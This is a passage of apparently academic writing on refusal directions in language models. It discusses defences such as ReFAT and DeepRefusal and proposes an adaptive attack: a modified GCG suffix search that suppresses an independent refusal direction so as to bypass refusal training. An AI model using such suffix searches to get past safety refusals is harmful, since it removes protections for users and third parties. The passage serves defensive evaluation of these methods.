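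The results of Joad and colleagues suggest that training will also miss kinds of refusal that its prompts don't cover, however often it recomputes the direction. Reasoning models may pose a further problem because their internal state changes as they write out their thoughts. Yang, Meier and colleagues argue in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that this makes refusal harder to control with one direction than it is in ordinary chat models.

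Adaptive prompts would test more directly whether a partial map of the refusal directions is adequate. An attacker could run the modified GCG search of Wollschläger and colleagues on a model trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal, rewarding suffixes that suppress an independent direction while keeping the usual refusal component high. If such suffixes were hard to find or rarely worked, the partial map would be adequate against that kind of attack. If they worked often, an attacker could bypass the defence without access to the model's activations at deployment.
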